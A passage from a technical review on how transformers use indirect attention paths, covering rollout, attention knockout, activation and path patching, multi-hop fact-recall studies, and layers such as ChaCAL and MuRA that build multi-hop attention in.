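Biccari and colleagues also compared the rollout ranking with one from a gradient-based method that estimates each variable's contribution to the prediction. On average, the two methods shared between 50% and 78% of their top six variables, far more than the 8% expected by chance. Across all 72 variables, however, the rankings were almost uncorrelated. Neither ranking is known to be correct, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. Biccari and colleagues say explicitly that rollout describes how attention spreads and doesn't provide a causal explanation.

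### How much influence direct attention already explains

A measure of indirect paths should also estimate total influence better than direct attention does. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) show that direct attention is already a fairly strong baseline. For each token in 85 documents, they averaged the direct attention it received over all heads and reading positions in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They compared this average with the Jacobian, which measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to tiny changes in each input token. This response includes the effects of indirect paths, feed-forward layers and changes in attention.

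With the average effect of position removed, the correlation between attention and influence was 0.534. Weighting the attention by the size of what each head writes from a token raised it to 0.635. The correlation was almost zero when attention and influence came from different documents.

To explain the match, Maiorca and colleagues split the Jacobian into one-hop and multi-hop paths, much like the earlier expansion of a two-layer model. If the multi-hop paths spread their influence evenly over tokens, they don't change the ranking, and direct attention is enough to determine it. A causal mask makes perfectly even spreading impossible, but much of the unevenness may depend on position, and their comparison removes the effect of position.

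The correlation leaves much unexplained. Some of that could come from indirect paths, but it could equally come from the feed-forward layers or from changes in where heads attend. To help narrow this down, one could add an across-layer score to direct attention and check whether the prediction improves. The correlation is also an average over all reading positions, so particular pairs of tokens could still depend on each other only indirectly.

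A good match with influence doesn't show that the influence took the measured path, either. Maiorca and colleagues repeated the influence measurement on Mamba and RWKV-4, two language models without attention. The most influential tokens in those models matched transformer attention about as well as the influential tokens in a transformer did. Some words matter more for predicting the rest of a text, whatever mechanism the model uses. RIFT's correlations have the same limitation, because replacing a token changes everything that depends on it. Finding the path requires leaving the token in place and cutting individual connections inside the model.

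## Confirming by intervention that a model uses an indirect path

Intervening on a model's internal connections can show whether an output depends on a path. In a small transformer trained on made-up facts, blocking one link of an indirect path makes nearly every two-fact answer wrong. In large pretrained models, there is good evidence that an unstated middle fact can affect the answer, but the information may need only one hop of attention to reach the answer.

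### Why attention weights can't show use

Suppose a head in the last layer puts all its attention on one token, and an analyst sets that head's output weights to zero. The head now adds nothing to the output, but every attention matrix stays the same because no attention layer comes after this one. Every score computed from those matrices also stays the same, including powers of one head's matrix, rollout and the best single route, so no such score can distinguish a path that the model uses from one that it ignores. This fits Li's finding that no summary of a head's matrix could predict how much removing the head would matter.

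### Blocking attention between positions

The simplest internal test, often called attention knockout, cuts the link between two positions:

1. Choose a source position, a reading position and a range of layers.
2. In every head of those layers, set the reading position's score for the source to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens.
3. Run the model and measure the change in its answer. A sensitive measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for a wrong one.
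4. Repeat with other layers and with unrelated positions as a control.

Biran and colleagues block seven layers at a time, because information that fails to arrive in one layer may arrive in the next.

Blocking a source before the softmax also increases the other weights in the row. If the source had a weight of 0.6, the softmax multiplies the others by 1/0.4, or 2.5, so the answer may change because the position now receives too much from other tokens. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax avoids this but shrinks the head's output. Blocking unrelated positions with similar weights shows how much of the change comes from the disruption itself.

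Several positions may also hold copies of the same information. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies a model that works through intermediate steps in internal vectors instead of written words. Blocking the answer position's attention to all six steps and the markers before and after them reduced accuracy to 3.8%. The model needs something from these positions to answer accurately, but the result doesn't show which of them it needs.

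### Activation patching

Blocking removes everything one position reads from another. Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the corresponding vector from another prompt, so it can test one particular piece of information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". An analyst saves a vector from the Louvre prompt, inserts it while running the model on the Colosseum prompt, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome toward Paris. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the test does not pick out parts of the model that only recognize English or a question about location.

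Inserting a vector from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether the original information is *necessary* for the answer. Inserting the original vector into the altered run tests whether that information is *sufficient* to restore the answer. If the answer requires two components together, damaging either one has an effect, but restoring only one does nothing. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but damaging only one does nothing.

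A successful patch at an intermediate token shows that useful information was there at that layer, but not how it arrived, because the vector already contains the effects of every earlier layer. Patching the same position at successive depths helps narrow down the layer where the information arrived.

Patches also need controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compares each patch with two control patches. The first uses vectors from a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens, and the second is applied to an equal number of random heads outside the suspected circuit. The original patch's effect counts as evidence for the circuit only if it is larger than the effect of either control.

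### Path patching

Path patching tests the connection between two components. The original procedure, from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), measures how much a sending head affects the output through a later, receiving head:

1. Run the original and altered prompts and save the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sending head its output from the altered prompt. Freeze all other heads at their original outputs, and let the feed-forward layers and normalization recompute. Save the value that the receiving head would have produced.
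3. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiving head set to this saved value, and measure the change in the answer.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 removes every route from the sender to the receiver through a third head. An analyst can also apply the change only to the receiver's queries, keys or values, to distinguish a relay from an effect on where the receiver attends.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. They give the original input to the paths that supposedly matter and a different input to all the others. If the explanation is complete, the output shouldn't change. The score is

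proportion explained = 1 − (average change in this test) / (average change when no path is treated as important)

They applied it to induction heads in a two-layer model and measured the change in loss for each token, using a version of the scale on which 0% means the induction heads' paths don't matter. The simple two-head account explained only 28% of the behavior. Adding routes through first-layer heads that pass on a token's own content, among other changes, raised this to 49%. The measure is strict because errors in opposite directions don't cancel, but the results show that a plausible path can leave much of the behavior unexplained.

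Testing every connection this way takes a lot of compute. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. These estimates help identify candidates to test with real patches, but they can miss sharply focused heads, as other gradient-based scores can.

### Separating the direct and indirect routes

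Suppose information can go from a source token to the answer position directly or through one intermediate token. Four runs separate these routes:

- **Block neither.** This gives the normal output.
- **Block the direct route.** The answer position can't attend to the source in any layer.
- **Block the indirect route.** The intermediate token can't attend to the source in any layer.
- **Block both.**

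Blocking the answer position's attention to the intermediate token would also cut the indirect route, but it would keep the answer position from reading that token's own meaning. Blocking the earlier link avoids this.

The table gives logit differences for four invented cases. The interaction is the result with neither route blocked, minus the two results with one route blocked, plus the result with both blocked.

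| Invented case | Block neither | Block direct | Block indirect | Block both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Each route can replace the other | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.0 | −3.4 |
| The answer needs both routes | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| Most of the effect comes from elsewhere | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

When the two routes contribute separately, the direct route adds 1.0 and the indirect route adds 3.0, whichever the analyst blocks first. When each route can replace the other, blocking only the indirect route causes a drop of 0.4, so an analyst could easily dismiss that route. Blocking it when the direct route is already blocked causes a drop of 3.8.

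The model may need both paths to produce the answer if the indirect path determines where the answer position attends and the direct path supplies the content. It would then make little sense to assign each path a separate share of the credit for the answer.

In the last case, a logit difference of 3.1 remains with both routes blocked. The information may travel through other tokens, or the model may give this answer a higher logit whatever the source token is. Replacing the source with a token that makes the other answer correct would distinguish these possibilities. If the logit difference hardly changes, the model isn't using the source.

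The choice of scale can make effects appear to interact when they don't. If the model chooses between only two answers, the logit differences of 4, 3, 1 and 0 in the first case correspond to probabilities of 98%, 95%, 73% and 50% for the correct answer. The interaction is zero in logits but −20 percentage points in probabilities. This looks like partial backup, but it arises only because the probability can't rise much above 98%.

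### Backup heads

Some heads become active only when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect. If an indirect path contributes 3.0 to the logit difference and backup heads restore 2.1, blocking the path lowers the logit difference by only 0.9.

An analyst can reduce this problem by freezing the attention patterns or outputs of other heads at their original values. However, if the indirect route works by changing where a later head attends, freezing that head can also remove part of the effect under study, so it is best to run the four conditions both with and without freezing. A larger effect with freezing suggests backup, while a smaller one suggests that the route works partly through the frozen heads.

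### A two-fact question about a city

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can combine the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is the bridge entity. The causal mask prevents "capital" and "state" from attending to "Dallas", which comes after them. The model can instead identify Texas at the position of "Dallas", and the final "is" can read it from there in one hop. Combining the two facts therefore doesn't require information from "Dallas" to pass through another token.

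Rewording the prompt as "Dallas is in a state whose capital is" allows the indirect route, because "state" comes after "Dallas" and can attend to it, and the final "is" can then attend to "state". The four conditions would block attention from the final "is" to "Dallas", from "state" to "Dallas", both, or neither. Other words between "Dallas" and the final "is" might also carry the information, so a more complete test would block attention from all of them to "Dallas".

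Patching can then show what "state" contributes to the answer. An analyst could run the same sentence with "Oakland" and insert its vector for "state" into the Dallas prompt. If the model uses the bridge at this position, its answer should move from Austin toward Sacramento. Inserting the vector from a sentence about Houston, another city in Texas, should leave the answer as Austin. Because "state" comes before "capital", its vector can't reflect that the question asks for a capital, but it could still contain several facts about Texas, including its capital.

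*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) separates the two factual steps in a similar way. It pairs prompts that differ only in the subject, then checks whether restoring a component recovers the bridge on the one-fact question or the final answer on the two-fact question. A component that recovers only the answer may not help find the bridge.

### What the 2024 studies found

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of LLaMA 2 on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge in this prompt is Stevie Wonder, described as "the singer of 'Superstition'". They took the model's internal vector at the end of that description, converted it into token probabilities, and measured the probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name.

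They then compared this with a prompt that named a different song or used a relation that didn't lead to Stevie Wonder. To test the second fact, they shifted the internal vector toward the bridge and checked whether the model's output became more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows how often each change went in the expected direction at each model's best layer.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
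|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct song increases recall of the bridge | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| The correct relation increases recall of the bridge | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| More recall brings the two outputs closer | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The evidence that models find the bridge was stronger than the evidence that they use it, and only the evidence for finding it clearly improved with model size. In the 7B model, both steps succeeded in up to 46% of prompts when the song changed, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated steps with success rates of 71% and 64% would both succeed in about 45% of prompts, so the combined figure adds little to the separate ones.

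The averages combine types of question with very different results. For questions about the president of the country with a given anthem, the second step succeeded in more than 80% of prompts at every model size. All these tests concern steps between facts. They also record only the direction of a very small change, so they don't show how much a model relies on the bridge.

Biran and colleagues looked more closely at where each fact appears. They first removed questions that a model could still answer when the source or the first relation was missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". They then used Patchscopes, which inserts an internal vector into a separate prompt and has the model generate a description of the entity the vector represents. The table covers questions that the models answered correctly. Percentages show how often the entity was readable, and layer numbers give the average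 layer where it first appeared.

| Model (layers) | Bridge at the source | Bridge at the last token | Answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
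| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appeared at the source before the answer appeared at the last token, which supports the idea that the models take two factual steps in sequence. At the last token, however, the answer appeared before the bridge on average in three of the six models. The averages cover different sets of questions, but they suggest that the last token doesn't always need a readable copy of the bridge before producing the answer.

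Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the last token to the source. They report that in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, at least one of three methods (blocking, Patchscopes or a projection onto the vocabulary) showed signs that information traveled between these positions. This isn't the rate at which blocking changed the answer. The link they tested is also a single hop, since in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the last word can attend directly to "Imagine".

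Biran and colleagues' final experiment, back-patching, takes a vector from a later layer and inserts it at an earlier layer of the same position, which lets the model process it again. At least one pair of layers produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that a model got wrong despite knowing both facts. This fits their explanation that the model sometimes finds the bridge too late. But a 32-layer model has up to 496 such pairs, and the rates count a success if any of them worked, so they don't measure how often one fixed pair would work.

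### A small model with a clear indirect path

Zhang and colleagues tested an indirect path more directly in their small eight-layer transformer, which learned 40,000 made-up facts. Each prompt contains one entity and two relations. The second relation's token can attend to the entity directly or read the bridge from the first relation's token.

Blocking attention between the two relation tokens in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy on two-fact questions almost to zero, while blocking it in lower layers, also three at a time, had almost no effect. The direct link to the entity was still open, but it wasn't enough to maintain accuracy.

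Patching supports the same account. Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer 5 vector at the first relation's position with one for the same bridge entity from a different fact. Once the model had learned to combine facts, it usually still answered correctly after this replacement, but replacing the vector with random noise lowered its accuracy. They also replaced the second relation's vector with one from a question with a different answer, to rule out that the correct answer was already stored there.

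This is evidence about tokens as well as facts, because information about which entity came before the first relation can reach it only through attention. The blocking experiment doesn't show whether the direct link is also necessary, because it left that link unblocked.

The model doesn't always develop this path. It failed almost completely on questions whose second fact had never appeared as the second step of a training question, even though it had learned the fact by itself. This kind of failure isn't limited to models trained only on the answer. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models to predict every token, and a standard transformer still answered almost no questions when the bridge had never appeared in a two-fact training example.

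### Whether the bridge comes before the answer

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu and colleagues dispute the idea that language models generally work through such chains one layer after another. They applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four factual steps that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. These are the average layers at which each entity first became readable in Llama:

| Factual steps | First bridge, at the subject | Second bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
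|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | – | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-step questions, the bridge still appears before the answer, which is consistent with the results of Biran and colleagues. On three-step questions, the answer appears before the second bridge, and on four-step questions it appears even before the first bridge.

Liu and colleagues suggest that early feed-forward layers recall several possible facts in parallel, and that attention in later layers extracts the relevant one. The order of appearance is only indirect evidence for this, because an entity can influence the answer before Patchscopes can read it, or be readable without influencing the answer. Liu and colleagues also warn that readings from early layers are noisy, although the four-step result remained after they filtered those readings.

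Their intervention partly supports early recall at the end of the prompt. They added noise to the subject, then copied individual vectors from the noisy run into a normal run. In GPT-J, disturbing the last few tokens in early layers affected the answer more than disturbing the subject's position, especially on longer chains. In Llama, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject.

Since only the subject differed between the runs, information from it must already have reached the last tokens through attention. However, the intervention doesn't show which facts this information represented or whether it took an indirect route. Parallel recall may be more important in the weaker model, but the experiment can't establish that the early information was the final answer.

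### When the facts are in the prompt

In *Read the Route*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a different situation, in which passages before the question give the model the necessary facts. One question asks where the author of *Princeps Pastorum* died. A passage identifies him as Pope John XXIII, and the model must connect this name to the description in the question.

They found eight heads in Qwen3-4B that carry information from a name in a passage to the words describing that person in the question. They selected the heads by how much of each head's output came from the correct name, a measure that includes value vectors and output weights as well as attention. To test whether the model needs these heads, they replaced each head's output with its average. The table gives accuracy in percent on two-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset.

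| Change to the model | Bridge described in the question | Bridge named in the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 62.5 |
| Average outputs for the eight heads | 19.7 | 53.6 |
| Only at the words of the description | 27.0 | – |
| At the same number of other tokens | 37.2 | – |

Replacing eight random heads from the same layers lowered performance by at most 4.0 points. The selected heads therefore matter, particularly for identifying whom a description refers to.

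This is also the best evidence here of an indirect path between tokens in a large pretrained model. The heads move information from the name to the description, and changing their output only at the description still lowers performance by 13.1 points. The model produces its answer at the end of the prompt, so the description's effect must reach that position through attention. However, the experiment doesn't block this second step, and replacing a head's whole output removes more than the information about the name.

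*Read the Route* also reports much larger drops for later steps, but they don't come from an intervention, since nothing inside the model was changed. For the second bridge of three-step questions, the correct entity was among the top five candidates in 85.3% of cases when the researchers used scores from every word of the question, and in 52.3% when they used only the last word's scores. For the third bridge of four-step questions, the rate fell from 85.0% to 36.2%. These comparisons show that the last word's scores leave out information available at other words, which is relevant to measuring attention, but they don't show that the answer depends on the later bridges.

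Changing a model's instructions doesn't test whether it uses an indirect path. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) told models which two of 18 documents contained the evidence. When both documents were in the last third, this hint raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 percentage points, which suggests that finding the evidence was part of the difficulty. But the hint also reduced the number of documents the model had to consider, and it didn't block any of the model's internal paths.

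### Explaining why a head attends to a token

Blocking can show that a link matters without explaining why the model formed it. Researchers at Anthropic address this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an internal vector into features that people can often interpret, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The attention score before the softmax then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

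s(i, j) ≈ Σₐ Σ_b fₐ(i)ᵀ · W_QK · f_b(j)

Here fₐ(i) is the part of token i's vector that comes from feature a, f_b(j) is the corresponding part for token j, and W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. Large terms show which features on the two tokens attract attention. Other terms account for biases and the parts of the vectors that the features don't capture.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to a connection between features. They do this between adjacent layers, so that every connection crosses at most one layer of attention. Otherwise, the number of possible head-to-head paths would grow exponentially with the number of layers in between.

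One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Earlier heads carry information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", which marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt and helps later heads at the second "Aunt" attend to it. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the later heads' keys, the model switched to generic aunt names. The intervention didn't change the values, so it shows that information carried from one token to another indirectly affects *where* the later heads attend.

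To get this result, Kamath and colleagues had to change about 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate when their patterns aren't frozen, which can also hide a route in the four-condition design.

In another example, the model checks whether a banana is yellow. The researchers found that some heads responded when the color and the fruit matched, and others when they didn't. Changing the color features that these heads used could switch the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first recalled the banana's color and then compared it with the word "yellow", so the apparent steps of a question can be misleading.

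The method explains the score for one token, but attention also depends on the scores of all competing tokens. In some examples, the parts the features didn't capture obscured earlier steps. None of the published examples is a two-fact question like the one about Dallas, so how the model finds an unstated bridge remains open.

### Rival explanations for a correct answer

Several mechanisms could lead a model to complete "Dallas is in a state whose capital is" with "Austin". They predict different results for three interventions, assuming that no backup route takes over. The intervention in the last column replaces the model's internal representation of Texas with one of California but leaves any separate information about Austin unchanged.

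| Mechanism | Words in between can't read "Dallas" | Final "is" can't read "Dallas" | Replace Texas with California |
|---|---|---|---|
| "State" finds the bridge and passes it on | Large drop | Little change | Sacramento |
| "Dallas" finds the bridge, and "is" reads it directly | Little change | Large drop | Sacramento |
| The model recalls Texas and Austin in parallel, then extracts Austin | Little change | Large drop | Austin |
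| The model has learned that Dallas and Austin often occur together | Little change | Large drop | Austin |

Blocking attention can identify an indirect path between tokens but can't distinguish between the last three mechanisms. Changing the bridge can reveal a step between facts, but the analyst can tell which tokens were involved only by changing it at one position at a time.

Shortcuts from co-occurrence are hard to exclude. Biran and colleagues' filters remove questions that a model can answer with part of the prompt missing, but not questions whose answer the model has memorized for the complete combination of source and relations. Zhang and colleagues saw this memorization early in training, when their small model favored the correct answer to some questions before a clear bridge had formed. Later the model answered the same kind of question through the bridge, so a correct answer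 alone doesn't show whether it used the bridge.

Biran et al. and Liu et al. could both often read the bridge entity at the subject's position, which gives considerable support to the idea that recall happens at a single position. One hop of direct attention could then carry the result to the end of the prompt.

The case for parallel recall is weaker on two-step questions, where Liu and colleagues found no reversal in the order of the layers. Some models also respond to a changed bridge as a stepwise account predicts. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a vision-language model was shown the Canadian flag and asked to name the region containing the country's capital. When the researchers changed only the internal components related to the country, the answer went from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". They had excluded tokens from the final answer when selecting these components.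 This suggests that the later facts depended on the country, but doesn't show whether the information passed through an intermediate token.

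## Building indirect paths into the attention layer

Blocking and patching test the paths that a trained model already has. Researchers can also build attention layers that follow indirect paths. If direct attention misses something important, models with these layers should do better on tasks that depend on what it misses. They do better on long chains when they have few layers, and they also do better when direct attention can't link every pair of tokens. They have shown little benefit so far in ordinary language modeling with many layers of full attention.

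### Restoring links that sparse attention removes

The idea comes from networks that process graphs, such as scientific papers linked by citations. In a graph attention network, a node can attend only to nodes that share an edge with it. Wang and colleagues replaced this attention with its personalized PageRank matrix, which lets each layer reach nodes several edges away. Their network, MAGNA, avoids computing powers of A. It starts with Z equal to the table of node vectors H and repeats the following step K times, where α is the chance of jumping back to the start:

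Z ← (1 − α)AZ + αH

MAGNA classified papers in three citation networks 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points more accurately than a graph attention network. Part of this gain came from the normalization and feed-forward parts that MAGNA adds. Adding diffusion alone to the graph attention network improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points, but removing it from the full model lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 2.4 points. Three MAGNA layers with six hops each also beat 18 ordinary graph attention layers, although both reach nodes up to 18 hops away.

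*Diffuser* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the same procedure to text. Each token attends to its neighbors, a few random tokens and a few global tokens that link to every other token. In a text of 4,096 tokens, only 11% of pairs have a direct link. The model repeats the step five times with α = 0.1, which puts 59% of the total weight on five-hop paths and 9% on direct attention.

Diffuser averaged 57.3% accuracy on Long Range Arena, a set of five classification tasks with long inputs. It averaged 52.4% without diffusion, and a standard transformer with full attention averaged 54.4%, so diffusion more than made up for the links missing from sparse attention. But BigBird, an earlier sparse model without diffusion, also beat the standard transformer, with 55.0%, so the comparison doesn't show that full attention lacks indirect paths. On WikiHop, where questions require combining several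 documents, Diffuser led the best earlier sparse model by only half a point.

The gains from MAGNA and Diffuser mostly show the value of restoring links that full attention already includes but the graph or sparse pattern left out. The same applies to *Graph4MM* (Ning, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which uses MAGNA's method on a graph of the sections and images in a document.

### ChaCAL

A better test starts from full attention. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, designed a layer called ChaCAL for texts in which the state of people or objects keeps changing. If V is the table of value vectors, a standard head computes AV, while ChaCAL computes

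Y = (1 − γ) · A(I − γA)⁻¹V

where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. By the same geometric series as in the unlimited discounted sum, this equals

Y = (1 − γ) · (A + γA² + γ²A³ + …)V

With γ = 0, only direct attention remains. Fagnou and colleagues use γ = 0.9, which gives direct attention a tenth of the total weight. Because this layer includes within-head paths, a discounted sum of attention powers describes part of the model's actual computation.

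The layer avoids computing the inverse by solving the triangular system

(I − γA)Y = (1 − γ)AV

For a single token i, this amounts to

y(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · [(1 − γ) · v(j) + γ · y(j)]

Token i receives a mixture of each token j's value vector v(j) and output y(j), which already includes what token j received from other tokens. In a standard head, token i receives only a mixture of the value vectors.

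Suppose token 4 attends only to token 3, token 3 to token 2, token 2 to token 1, and token 1 to itself. In a standard head, token 4 receives only token 3's value vector. With ChaCAL and γ = 0.9, it receives token 3's value vector with weight 0.10, token 2's with weight 0.09 and token 1's with weight 0.81. Weight collects on the first token, as it does in GTD. In practice, Fagnou and colleagues remove self-attention from the matrix inside the inverse, which reduces token 1's weight in this example to less than 0.2.

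### How many layers a chain of changes needs

Fagnou and colleagues argue that a standard transformer needs several layers to do the same job. They represent a text as a graph in which each state links to the earlier states that determine it. If the longest chain in this graph has n links, they claim that the model needs at least

⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉

attention layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A chain of 15 changes would require four layers, and a chain of 31 would require five.

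The argument uses the same doubling as k-hop lookup. If each state holds information from up to 2ᴸ − 1 links back after L layers, another layer extends this range to 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1.

Doubling shows that this many layers can be enough. Fagnou and colleagues conclude that fewer can't be enough by assuming that an attention layer can never connect two states that have no direct link in the graph. They compare a state to a cell in a linked list, which contains the address of the next cell but not of any later one.

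The proof relies heavily on this assumption. Fagnou and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead use attention to gather the whole sequence and then work out the answer in a feed-forward layer, although they expect this only in models with far more parameters than the task needs. Their theorem therefore applies only to transformers that solve the task in one natural way. The k-hop bound of Sanford and colleagues doesn't assume a particular method, but it depends on an unproved conjecture.

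### Results on chains and moving boxes

The first test used sequences of 128 numbers, divided into 16 blocks of eight. The first block contained random values, and each later block listed the positions of the previous block's numbers in shuffled order. For every position, the model had to predict the whole chain of references leading back to the first block. The longest chain had 15 links, so the model needs four layers according to the theorem.

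The second test used descriptions of boxes, such as "The camera is in Box F", followed by instructions to add, remove or move their contents. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave the contents of every box. Most instructions in the original version name the items, but in the harder version every move refers only to "the contents" of a box, so the model has to track what was in it. In this test, a standard layer came before the ChaCAL layer because the model first has to interpret each sentence.

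| Model | Chains of references (%) | Boxes, original (%) | Boxes, harder (%) | Relative training time on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard layer | 49.9 | – | – | – |
| 2 standard layers | 77.6 | 45.1 | 58.8 | 1.00 |
| 3 standard layers | 90.9 | 65.3 | 84.8 | 1.46 |
| 4 standard layers | 98.5 | 83.7 | 94.3 | 1.90 |
| 5 standard layers | 100 | 84.6 | 97.0 | 2.37 |
| 1 ChaCAL layer | 100 | – | – | – |
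| 1 standard and 1 ChaCAL layer | – | 70.6 | 99.1 | 1.36 |

A single ChaCAL layer solves the first task, while a standard layer with the same number of parameters scores 49.9%. The standard models improve steadily with depth and approach a perfect score at the predicted four layers, although only the five-layer model solved the task in every run. The task suits ChaCAL unusually well because each number gives the exact location to look at next.

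On the harder box task, the model with ChaCAL slightly outperforms a model with five standard layers and takes 43% less time to train. On the original version, it scores about 25 points higher than a model with two standard layers but 13 points lower than one with four. This second comparison is less certain because the ChaCAL model's results varied widely between runs.

To test ordinary language modeling, Fagnou and colleagues replaced the attention in a pretrained GPT-2 with ChaCAL and fine-tuned the model on web text. Its perplexity was 21.5, slightly worse than the 20.2 reached after the same fine-tuning with standard attention. They note that this test favors standard attention because GPT-2 was pretrained with it. Each version was run only once. They leave training a language model with ChaCAL from scratch to future work.

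### Why the gain is limited to chains and shallow models

Fagnou and colleagues give two reasons for the lack of improvement. Ordinary text rarely requires tracking long series of changes, and large models have enough layers to do it anyway. By their formula, GPT-2's 12 layers are enough to track a chain of 4,095 changes, while the model can process only 1,024 tokens at a time.

The ChaCAL layer is also limited because it computes its attention matrix before the first hop and uses the same matrix for every hop. Each token's next link must therefore be identifiable from the token's representation at the start of the layer. This works for the chains of references, but the information a token receives in one hop can't change where it attends in the next.

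In the two-key lookup prompts, if "lamp = Q" comes before "red = lamp", ChaCAL can follow the path from the final position through the second "lamp" to Q. In the opposite order, the causal mask blocks that relay, so the final position would have to read "lamp" first and use it to form a new query. A single ChaCAL layer can't do this, but a standard transformer can with another layer.

### Newer layers with several steps

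Eitan, Yehudai and Maron (2026) partly address this limitation in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval*. They study hybrid models, such as Kimi K3 and Gemma 3, which save computation by combining a few full-attention layers with many cheaper ones. Their test task is function composition. The input contains tables for m functions, each mapping the numbers 1 to n to numbers in the same range, followed by a starting number x. The model has to output f₁(f₂(…fₘ(x))).

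A conventional block, with one full-attention layer and several cheaper layers, provably needs a capacity that grows at least as fast as √n to compose even two functions. Letting the later layers read the few tokens with the highest attention weights doesn't remove this limit. The proof uses an established result about how much information several parties must exchange, so it doesn't depend on the conjecture behind the k-hop bound.

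Their alternative, MuRA, collects the tokens to which each token attends most strongly, then the tokens to which *those* attend most strongly, and so on for m hops. The collected set is fixed, but unlike in ChaCAL, each later layer computes new queries to attend to it and so can select different information from it.

One MuRA block with m hops can compose m functions without growing wider or deeper as n increases. Composing m + 1 functions with m hops requires a larger model as n grows. In experiments with one to four hops, trained models were nearly perfect up to the expected number of functions and performed poorly beyond it. This is strong evidence that extra hops help when there is only one full-attention layer. But the tests were synthetic, and the lower bounds don't apply to a model with many such layers.

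Dastani, Shakeri and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, add extra hops to linear attention for images. Linear attention avoids the softmax and writes the attention matrix as a product of two thin matrices, A = QKᵀ. Its powers are then cheap to apply, because for example

A³ = Q(KᵀQ)²Kᵀ

and KᵀQ is a small matrix whose size doesn't depend on the number of image patches. The model learns how much weight to give each number of hops.

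Repeated averaging also makes patches more alike, so an object becomes harder to separate from its background. Dastani and colleagues therefore add a second branch in which each patch attends only to its immediate neighbors. They report better results than both linear and standard attention on classification, segmentation and object detection. These comparisons test the complete layer, so they don't separate the effect of the hops from that of the local branch. They also note that softmax attention concentrates weight on strong matches better than linear attention does, so the extra hops may partly compensate for weaker direct attention.

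*Back Attention* (2025) describes a different kind of indirect path that lets lower layers read from higher ones. In an arithmetic task that required combining two sums, this raised a one-layer transformer's accuracy from 83.8% to 93.8%. Adding a second ordinary layer instead raised it to 92.5%, so the new connection again improved accuracy about as much as an extra layer.

### The runway cascade

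Lee and Clark (2026) reach nearly the opposite diagnosis in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*. They call the set of indirect paths between two tokens a runway. In their view, runways in standard models already carry too much redundant information, and direct attention can't control it well.

They support this with an upper limit, similar to that of Barbero and colleagues, on how strongly token d's vector can respond to a small change in token s's vector r layers earlier:

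‖∂h_d/∂h_s‖ ≤ Cʳ · [(I + Aᵣ) · … · (I + A₂)(I + A₁)](d, s)

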